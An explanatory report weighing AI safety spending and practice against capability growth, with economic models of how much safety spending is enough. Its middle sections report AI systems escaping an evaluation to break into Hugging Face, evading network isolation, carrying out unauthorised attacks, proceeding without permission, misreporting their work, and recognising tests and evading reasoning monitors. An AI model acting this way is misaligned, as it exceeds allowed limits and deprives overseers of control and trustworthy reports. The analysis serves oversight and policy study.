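Actual spending resembles the example. Outside funding for AI safety was about $0.46 billion in 2025 and may reach nearly $1 billion in 2026, while frontier companies' research spending will probably rise from $57.7 billion to more than $100 billion. With round figures of $1 billion and $100 billion for 2026, safety's share would rise from 0.8% to 1.0%, and the gap would widen from $57 billion to $99 billion. But $100 billion is roughly a minimum, and if frontier companies spend $125 billion, safety's share would stay at 0.8%.

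### OpenAI's spending beside safety staff and papers

OpenAI's research spending grew by 146% in 2025, from $7.81 billion to $19.18 billion. Safety work grew more slowly on every available measure, though the measures differ widely.

| | Growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research spending | 146% | 2024 to 2025 |
| Coefficient Giving's safety commitments | 109% | 2024 to 2025 |
| Safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences | 101% | 2024 to 2025 |
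| Other papers at those conferences | 35% | 2024 to 2025 |
| Technical and policy safety staff | 40% a year | 2022 to 2025 |
| Technical safety staff | 21% a year | Curve fitted to 2010–2025 |

The last figure, from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, is probably too low because McAleese's counts for the early years are inflated, which makes growth look slower. The 40% figure, based on his totals for 2022 and 2025, may be too high because he included more organisations in the 2025 count.

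The 146% measures growth in dollars, and none of the safety figures is in dollars. Spending can grow without more staff, since a company that keeps the same 1,000 researchers but triples the computing each one uses may double its research spending. A headcount, meanwhile, would show no growth even if every safety researcher had ten times as many chips. The 146% also covers only one company, whereas the staff and paper counts cover a whole field.

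Comparing paper counts avoids both problems, and by that measure safety is clearly growing faster, by 101% against 35%. Staff comparisons are less conclusive. One reader of McAleese's analysis estimated from another chart that the capabilities field grows by 30% to 40% a year, which is faster than the 21% for technical safety staff but no faster than the 40% for all safety staff. The paper counts deserve more weight because they use the same method for both fields, but they leave out unpublished research at frontier companies, where capabilities work may be growing fastest.

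Staff counts and grants also leave out the computing that companies use for safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models takes computing equal to about 20% of the inference computing being monitored. OpenAI's research computing may cost $33 billion in 2026. If a third of that is monitored inference, which is a guess, the monitoring costs $2.2 billion a year, more than twice all outside funding for safety. If this monitoring counts as safety work, it may be the fastest-growing part, though it could fairly be called a cost of doing business, because OpenAI can't safely train its models without it.

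### How automated research weakens headcounts

Nobody knows how much an hour of an AI agent's work is worth, but its effect on a headcount is easy to calculate:

effective researchers = people × (1 + agent hours per human hour × value of an agent hour)

By August 2026, Anthropic's research departments had about 19 agent hours for each human hour. If an agent hour is worth 5% of a researcher's hour, 100 researchers at that ratio do the work of 195 people. At a safety nonprofit with two agent hours per human hour, 100 researchers do the work of 110. The first team does 1.8 times as much work as the second, even though their headcounts are equal. If an agent hour is worth 20% of a researcher's hour, the first team does 3.4 times as much.

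Agents can do safety research too, so automation needn't favour capabilities. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research systems, to find weaknesses before another model does. According to the news agency RBC-Ukraine (2026), OpenAI also uses agents to audit its models for misbehaviour. How much automation helps each side depends largely on who has the computing power, and frontier companies have far more than safety nonprofits. A company could quietly double or halve its automated safety research by reassigning chips, without hiring or dismissing anyone.

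An agent's safety research is harder to trust than its capabilities research. If an agent claims to have made a program faster, a researcher can time the program, but if it claims to have found no dangerous behaviour in a model, the researcher has to find out whether it looked properly. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model could alter the results of evaluations or mislead researchers about experiments, and that such work might look ordinary. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. An estimate of automated safety labour should therefore count only work that people can check.

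### Capability scores beside safety scores

The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. METR measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. It found that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, so it more than tripled each year.

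Epoch AI's index has no natural zero, so percentage changes in it are meaningless. A rise of 17 points works out to 11%, but that figure can't be compared with a tripling or with a percentage rise in safety scores. It does make sense to ask whether safety measures get better or worse as models become more capable.

Evidence from OpenAI's 2026 models conflicts on whether AI development is outpacing safety work. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports two large improvements over the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model is better at refusing harmful cybersecurity requests that use tricks to get round the safeguards. It also did better on a test that OpenAI built after its agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI gave each model the hardest tasks from that evaluation and planted a tempting target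 in the surrounding security systems, to see whether the model would attack the target instead of doing its task.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But it says the new model's reasoning is harder to monitor. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6 Astra more often carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches a target by corrupting software that the target uses.

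| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to attack the planted target | 56% | 0% | Safer |
| Refusals of disguised cyber requests | 59% | 91.5% | Safer |
| Flags for serious misbehaviour, Sol = 100 | 100 | About 50 | Safer |
| Completed supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulations | 6.3% | 29.2% | Less safe |
| Ease of monitoring the model's reasoning | – | Lower than Sol's | Less safe |

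OpenAI ran the planted-target test without its cyber safeguards, and AISI also tested the model without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so the safeguards don't explain the disagreement. The results may differ because OpenAI counted attempts, while AISI counted completed attacks, which also depend on skill. For example, both models could have attempted an attack in 40% of AISI's runs. If GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 16% of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 73%, the results would be close to the actual 6.3% and 29.2%, even though the models were equally willing to attack.

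Skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and did it anyway, justifying it as harmless or not explicitly forbidden. That is a failure to follow instructions, regardless of the model's skill. AISI also cautioned that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation. OpenAI's test resembled a known incident, and a model may learn to avoid a familiar kind of mistake without becoming more cautious in general.

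Misbehaviour can increase even when its rate falls. If the rate of serious flags halves while companies give their models three times as many tasks, the number of flags rises by 50%. Longer tasks, which METR's measure tracks, also give a model more chances to do something wrong before anyone checks.

GPT-6.2 Astra is more capable than GPT-6 Astra but scored about the same on most alignment tests. According to the system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes, it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the systems that monitor its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests should become more misleading as models learn to recognise them. He may well be right, but the scores alone aren't enough evidence for that conclusion.

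The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a broader measure. Seven experts grade companies on 37 indicators, including risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very advanced AI.

| | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
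| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

Of the eight companies with two grades, one improved, four got worse and three stayed the same. In "existential safety", which concerns the control of the most dangerous future systems, the best grade was D+ and six companies failed. The grades are reviewers' judgements, and the institute openly uses the index to pressure companies. Reviewers may also expect more as models become more powerful, in which case a company would have to improve to keep the same grade. Even on that reading, four of the eight companies fell behind.

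### The safetywashing study

A safety score can also improve only because models have become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tests how often this happens. The title means presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety.

Ren and colleagues collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the results on a common scale and combined them into one capability score for each model using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that varies most between models. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the models' results, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others.

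Next, they ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings matched. With n models and no ties, this rank correlation is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 for safety. Four of them differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4, and the correlation is 1 − 24 ÷ 120, or 80%. The correlation can range from −100% for opposite rankings to 100% for identical ones.

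Two popular tests of how well a model satisfies people's preferences correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers in 80 conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The correlations with the amount of computing used in training were almost the same, at 79.8% and 61.5%. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low, so on their evidence these two tests measure much the same thing as a capability benchmark.

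With only 26 models, the correlations are imprecise. Assuming all 26 had scores on both benchmarks, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 57% to 90% for MT-Bench and 31% to 81% for Chatbot Arena. The true uncertainty is larger, because several models came from the same developer and aren't independent. The MT-Bench correlation is still fairly securely above the 40% line, but the Chatbot Arena correlation could be below it.

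A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability, because a model that understands instructions better may cause fewer accidents. But that improvement would have come anyway as companies built more capable models, so it is weak evidence about whether safety research is keeping up. Correlation also can't show what caused the improvement, since the companies with the most computing power may also put the most effort into safety. A low correlation doesn't guarantee quality, as Ren and colleagues point out, because a benchmark that scored models at random would also have one.

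The recommendation that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability would be useful for system cards. Calculating that correlation requires results from many models, though, and a system card usually compares only two or three from one company.

A later OpenAI article, published in December 2026 and reported by RBC-Ukraine, describes a different weakness. Fixed tests cover only known problems, and capable models can recognise a test and adjust their answers to score better, which can make them look safer than they are. OpenAI also found that models with a stronger tendency to reason about how they are being judged obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests, so a fixed test can also make a model look less safe than it is. Test results therefore need checking against behaviour in actual use.

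### GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's own thresholds

A company's own safety policy can help avoid some of these measurement problems because it states in advance what should happen at each level of capability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels: High capabilities could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical ones could create new routes. The *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before a High model is deployed. It requires them during development as well for a Critical model, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

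In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. The dates below show how OpenAI applied this rule to GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Said that it could not rule out the Critical level, and paused Astra work that lacked stricter controls |
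| August 18 | Still had many tasks paused and its largest planned training run on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted a large training run under new requirements |
| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Released GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI met the requirement for release, by its own judgement, since it spent the four weeks before the launch strengthening and testing safeguards. It did worse on the requirement for development. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing Astra work that didn't yet meet the new controls, so some of that work had been running without them, on a model that may already have been Critical. The model must have gained its abilities before the evaluations detected them, so the safeguards were late by an unknown number of days.

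The date on which a company can no longer rule out the capability is a fairer starting point than the date of its formal rating. Counting from September 1, when OpenAI formally rated the model Critical, would give a better result, but a company decides when to make that rating and could improve its record by waiting. OpenAI deserves some credit for announcing when it could no longer rule out the capability and for stopping work, which is the right response to missing safeguards.

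A company can also follow its policy and still have a serious failure. The models that broke into Hugging Face did not include Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so OpenAI's policy did not require safeguards for them during development. OpenAI says its retrospective tests suggest that the safeguards it was using for customers, but not in that evaluation, would have prevented the attack.

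### The September incident and GPT-6.1 Astra

An incident on September 20 tested the new safeguards. An OpenAI research model in training, which was supposed to have no internet access, exploited a gap in the network controls and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

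In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause a run if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If this alert was in that category, the response took five times as long as it should have. The monitoring worked, but the isolation failed and the response was slow.

OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026). The company also built a control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of receiving a command. This system will help if the two-and-a-half-hour delay in September was technical, but it will make little difference if people spent most of that time deciding what to do.

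OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a separate model, in October, but cancelled the release after internal tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the tests showed the model was better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. The model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

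The cause may be training that made the model more useful but less safe. OpenAI had reduced what it calls "model laziness", the habit of giving up before a task is complete. A model that has learned to keep going past obstacles may treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called safety and alignment a matter of trade-offs.

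GPT-6.1 Astra therefore gives opposite results on two of the tests. The model's capability outpaced its safety, but the release requirement worked, because OpenAI held the model back. Seven weeks later, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which had about the same alignment scores as GPT-6 Astra. The extra time seems to have reversed the decline in alignment without adding much further improvement.

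### When companies change the requirements

A company can also pass the requirements test by weakening its policy. The Future of Life Institute finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if models approached certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have a durable one to replace it.

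Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. If an Anthropic model reached a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready, and a rival was equally advanced, the old policy would have required Anthropic to pause, while the new one would allow it to continue.

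A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops and a less careful one doesn't, the pause may only put the less careful company in front. That could justify Anthropic's decision, but it doesn't make the safeguards any more ready. A fair test would judge each model against the policy in force when its training began, and report separately any requirement the company has since dropped.

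OpenAI is also revising its rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and at least some of its changes make them stricter. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. Ideally, they would do this with a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in aviation and nuclear power.

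### Indicators to publish each year

Once a year, each frontier company could publish five figures that would cover most of the data needed for the three tests. An outside body could check the figures and run the behavioural tests.

| Indicator | Evidence from 2026 | Sign that safety is catching up |
|---|---|---|
| Safety's share of research computing and staff time | No company publishes it | Rises under an unchanged definition |
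| Unauthorised actions in unseen tests, with attempts and successes counted separately | Completed attacks in AISI's simulations rose from 6.3% to 29.2% | Attempts per task fall faster than the number of tasks grows |
| Share of deliberate test sabotage that monitors catch | GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitoring better in some tests | Stays level or rises with each more capable model |
| Days of work on a possibly Critical model without the required safeguards | Unknown for GPT-6 Astra before August 7 | Zero |
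| Time from a serious alert to a stop | About 2.5 hours on September 20 | Within the company's own limit |

Companies would also need a shared measure of capability, so that they could compare a model's safety score with how powerful it is. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower number is better. For the figures to be comparable, every company would have to use the same unseen text and adjust for differences in how models divide text into pieces. Altman and Brockman also want developers to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the priority would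 be the ability to monitor models.

Safety work would be catching up if, for two years in a row, new models were more capable but attempted fewer unauthorised actions in total, monitors caught at least as much sabotage as before, and no company worked on a possibly Critical model without the safeguards it had promised. A rising share of computing and staff for safety would help explain such a result but would not be enough to show that safety was catching up, since a company can spend more on safety and still fall behind.

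## Deciding how much safety spending would be enough

In 2025 the world spent an estimated $1.8 billion on AI safety and 31 times as much on other AGI research. Without a standard for how much safety spending is enough, that ratio can't show whether there is a shortfall. Comparing the pace of the two fields can't settle the question either, because safety work could be catching up and still be far too small.

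Economists have mostly proposed cost-benefit analysis, under which society keeps spending until another dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. AI researchers and companies have instead named a share of research budgets or computing to devote to safety, which doesn't require estimating the risk.

### The value of removing a 1% risk of death

US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. The figure reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to avoid one expected death.

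The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the same figure to AI, as Gilson (2026) reports:

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

Removing a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person (about $86,000). Spread over 20 years, that comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP. Jones also points to Covid-19, when the US gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

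The $100,000 per person is the value of removing the whole risk. If spending removes only a tenth of it, that reduction is worth $10,000 per person. A budget therefore also depends on how much each dollar reduces the risk.

### Jones's model

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, imagines a selfish person who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. The person maximises:

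enjoyment of consumption now + chance of survival × value of the rest of life

Spending on safety lowers the first term and raises the chance of survival. Written in terms of the share of output spent each year, Jones's risk formula is:

remaining risk = initial risk × [(1 − m) + m × (1 − e)^(s × T)]

Here m is the fraction of the risk that money can remove at all, e is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a full year's output would eliminate, s is the share of output spent each year, and T is the number of years before the danger arrives. In the baseline, the initial risk is 1%, m and e are both 0.5, and T is 10. Jones finds that the optimal spending is 15.8% of output a year. Over ten years this adds up to 1.58 years of output, which leaves a third of the removable risk (0.5^1.58) and lowers the total risk to 0.67%.

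| One change from the baseline | Optimal share of output a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

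Jones also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random, including an initial risk from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. One per cent of US output is more than $310 billion a year, about 170 times what the world spent on AI safety in 2025.

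### Ten years of spending and one year of cost

These shares look too high for the assumptions behind them. US output is about $31 trillion a year. In the baseline, spending all of one year's output lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which for 340 million Americans avoids 850,000 expected deaths at about $36 million each. The first dollars spent avoid deaths at a lower cost, about $26 million each, but this is still too expensive for a selfish American who values a life at $10 million, so that person shouldn't spend anything.

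The discrepancy seems to come from the length of the period. Jones's formula counts how much ten years of spending reduces the risk, but only one year of lost consumption. Counting all ten years of lost consumption changes the optimum in the same way as dividing the initial risk by ten. The 8.3% that Jones gives for a 0.5% risk then applies to a 5% risk, and the 15.8% applies to a 10% risk. Below a risk of about 2.4%, the best amount to spend is zero.

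A rule from information security supports this correction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a 2026 work on controlling AI agents, applies Gordon and Loeb's finding that, under broad assumptions, the optimal spending on protection never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. The rule holds when risk falls exponentially with spending, as the removable risk does in Jones's model. The expected loss from that risk is $50,000 per person (0.5% × $10 million), so spending should not exceed $18,500 per person, or about 2% of output a year for a decade. Spending 15.8% of output a year would cost about $136,000 per person over the decade.

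Jones's conclusion still holds for people who think the risk is much higher than 1%. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With the correction, those estimates justify spending 8% to 16% of output a year.

The case for spending more may also hold at a 1% risk if the first dollars are very effective. Jones's quick version of the calculation assumes that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level. The optimal spending is then 0.01 × 1% × $10 million, or $1,000 per person. Spread over ten years, that would be $34 billion a year for the US, or 19 times the world's safety spending in 2025. On this assumption, doubling the current $1.8 billion a year for a decade would avoid about 23,500 expected American deaths, at a cost of $0.8 million each.

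The cost of saving an American life through AI safety could be $0.8 million or $26 million, depending on an untested assumption. Better evidence on what the next billion dollars would achieve would be more useful for setting the budget than a more precise estimate of the value of a life.

### Uncertain risks and the price of extinction

Nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk against past cases. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari notes that overconfidence and question framing distort expert surveys. He also points out that a government might dislike acting on a probability it can't trust, and might prepare for the worst plausible one instead. Uncertainty about the risk could therefore justify more spending as well as less.

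*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) raises a different objection, that work such as Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people without asking what incentives it would have to harm or help them. If such a system would often do better by cooperating with people than by harming them, the risk of harm is lower than the chance of misalignment.

The $10 million figure may also not apply to large risks. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk may not be able to pay $1 million to avoid a 10% risk. And extinction may be better or worse than the sum of everyone's deaths, since it also ends the species.

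Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, tests the valuation on asteroids, which can also kill everyone. She estimates that American work on deflecting them cost $3 billion and lowered the risk of a collision devastating to the US by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. In a population of 340 million, that prevents about 4,100 expected deaths, at roughly $0.75 million each. Counting only asteroids large enough to threaten civilisation raises the cost per death prevented to about $1.2 million, still far below $10 million.

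On that evidence, removing a 1% extinction risk would be worth $7,500 per person instead of $100,000. But a budget shows what a government was willing to pay, which may be less than it should have paid. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority, so public indifference probably isn't the reason spending is low.

Assumptions about the value of growth also matter. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask how much risk of immediate extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for AI that raises economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. With a discount rate of 3%, the answer is 0.28% if extra wealth soon loses most of its value, and 45% if its value declines more slowly. Both assumptions fall within the range that economists use.

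Even people who accept the risk may have less reason to prevent it. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) show that the prospect of extinction makes people more impatient, because they may not live to enjoy the results of an investment. With a 1% chance of extinction each year, a benefit 50 years away is worth about 40% less. For a danger expected within a decade, the benefit of preventing it falls by only 10%.

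### Counting people in other countries

Jones's baseline counts only the benefit to the person who pays, but a safer AI system would protect everyone. If all 8 billion people count equally, the first dollars spent in the baseline save a life for about $1.1 million instead of $26 million. A government that spends up to $10 million to save a life on the roads could then save one through AI safety for far less.

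Few governments value foreigners that highly. An extension of Jones's model uses foreign aid to estimate how much governments do value them. In the extended model, people divide their income between consumption, aid that saves lives now, and AI safety. Including this modest concern for others raises Jones's quick estimate from 1.8% to about 4% of a year's output. Aid is a rough guide to that concern, since governments also give it for diplomatic reasons, and many have cut it.

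Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, even without placing a high value on people who haven't been born yet. They reject the argument from future generations as a guide for democratic governments because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

The best health charities save a life for about $5,000, a figure often raised against Jones's approach. Defenders answer that this is the cost of saving a life and can't be compared with the $10 million people would pay to save one. That is correct, but the $1.1 million is also a cost, and it is 220 times higher than the charities' figure. A donor who wants to save as many people as possible now should choose the charities, unless AI safety is far more effective than Jones's baseline assumes. In a discussion of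 *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025), its author, Impatient_Longtermist, replies that Jones is addressing policymakers, who rarely choose between AI safety and malaria nets.

Counting lives in every country also makes it harder to get any one country to pay. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so about 96% of the lives that American spending saves would be in other countries. Those countries could wait for the US to pay, and Chevalier finds that few countries outside the US and Europe spend a meaningful amount on asteroid defence.

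### A third of research budgets

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; published in *Science* in May 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues call on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They justify this share by citing the stakes and describe it as comparable to funding for capabilities, but they don't derive it from an estimate of the risk.

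A third of frontier companies' research spending in 2025 would have been about $19 billion. By the central estimate, the companies spent $1.4 billion, or 2.4%, on safety. The broadest estimate, which includes instruction-following, security and product safeguards, was still only 15%. The broadest estimate is the fairer one to compare with a third, because Bengio and colleagues also count work on bias, robustness and defences against misuse as safety.

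A company can meet a safety target set as a share of research spending by relabelling product work as safety. The required amount also grows with capabilities spending, whether or not the danger grows as fast. At $100 billion of research spending, a one-third target would require about $33 billion.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date", over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received close to that much. Its leaders had to rely on a much smaller allocation that OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and the company repeatedly refused their requests for chips, according to Quartz. In May 2024 both leaders left, and OpenAI folded the team into its wider research, according to Goldman (2024). OpenAI's leadership has since said that the company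 still upholds the commitment.

OpenAI's 20% promise is hard to check because the company never set a clear way to calculate it. It could have meant 20% every year or 5% a year for four years. The words "to date" also limited it to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If that was 100 units and the total tripled every year, OpenAI would have 2,700 units in 2026. At 5% of the 2023 amount, safety would then get five units a year, or about 0.2% of the total. A useful promise would state the total, the period and the work that counts, and let an outsider check the records.

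### Whether safety research could absorb the money

The table compares four standards with the $1.8 billion spent in 2025. It uses the earlier estimate of $3.7 million a year for each safety researcher at a company, including computing.

| Standard | $ billion a year | Multiple of 2025 spending | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of frontier companies' research computing | 7 | 4 | 1,900 |
| A third of frontier companies' research spending | 19 | 11 | 5,200 |
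| Jones's quick estimate, over ten years | 34 | 19 | 9,200 |
| 1% of US output | 310 | 170 | 84,000 |

About 1,370 people worked on AI safety in 2025. If the field keeps growing by 40% a year, it will take four years to reach 5,200 people and twelve to reach 84,000. Outside organisations could therefore be limited more by the supply of qualified people than by money. This matters less for frontier companies, which already employ about 5,000 researchers and could move some of them to safety within months.

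A company can increase safety spending faster on computing than on hiring. It could run more tests or use more of its chips to monitor its models. But Bengio and colleagues argue that simply training bigger models won't solve the main safety problems, and that some may need breakthroughs. Adding chips won't necessarily speed up those breakthroughs by the same proportion.

Researchers outside the companies also need access to the models. A university can buy chips, but it can't study the inner workings of a model that its developer keeps private. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to require that outside auditors can inspect and retrain frontier models from the start of development. Such access would cost little compared with any amount in the table and could make existing grants more useful.

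Extra safety funding may also speed up the AI development that makes safety work necessary. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, an appeal by a funder of such work, argues that companies have an incentive to prefer safety research that improves their finances. For example, a model that follows instructions better is also easier to sell. If a project lowers the risk by 0.03 percentage points but brings forward a more dangerous model that adds 0.02 points, the net reduction is 0.01 points, a third of the apparent one. Jones's model leaves this effect out because it treats safety spending as separate from AI development. Lashkari considers the two hard to separate in practice.

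Safety spending can include economic growth that a country gives up by developing AI more slowly, as well as money for research. Most of what the US "spent" on Covid-19 was likewise output it gave up. Jones sees little chance of one company slowing down alone, since each expects its rivals to race ahead anyway. He suggests a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research. The tax would also make development more expensive for every company that paid it, so it could lower the risk even before there were enough researchers to spend the money.
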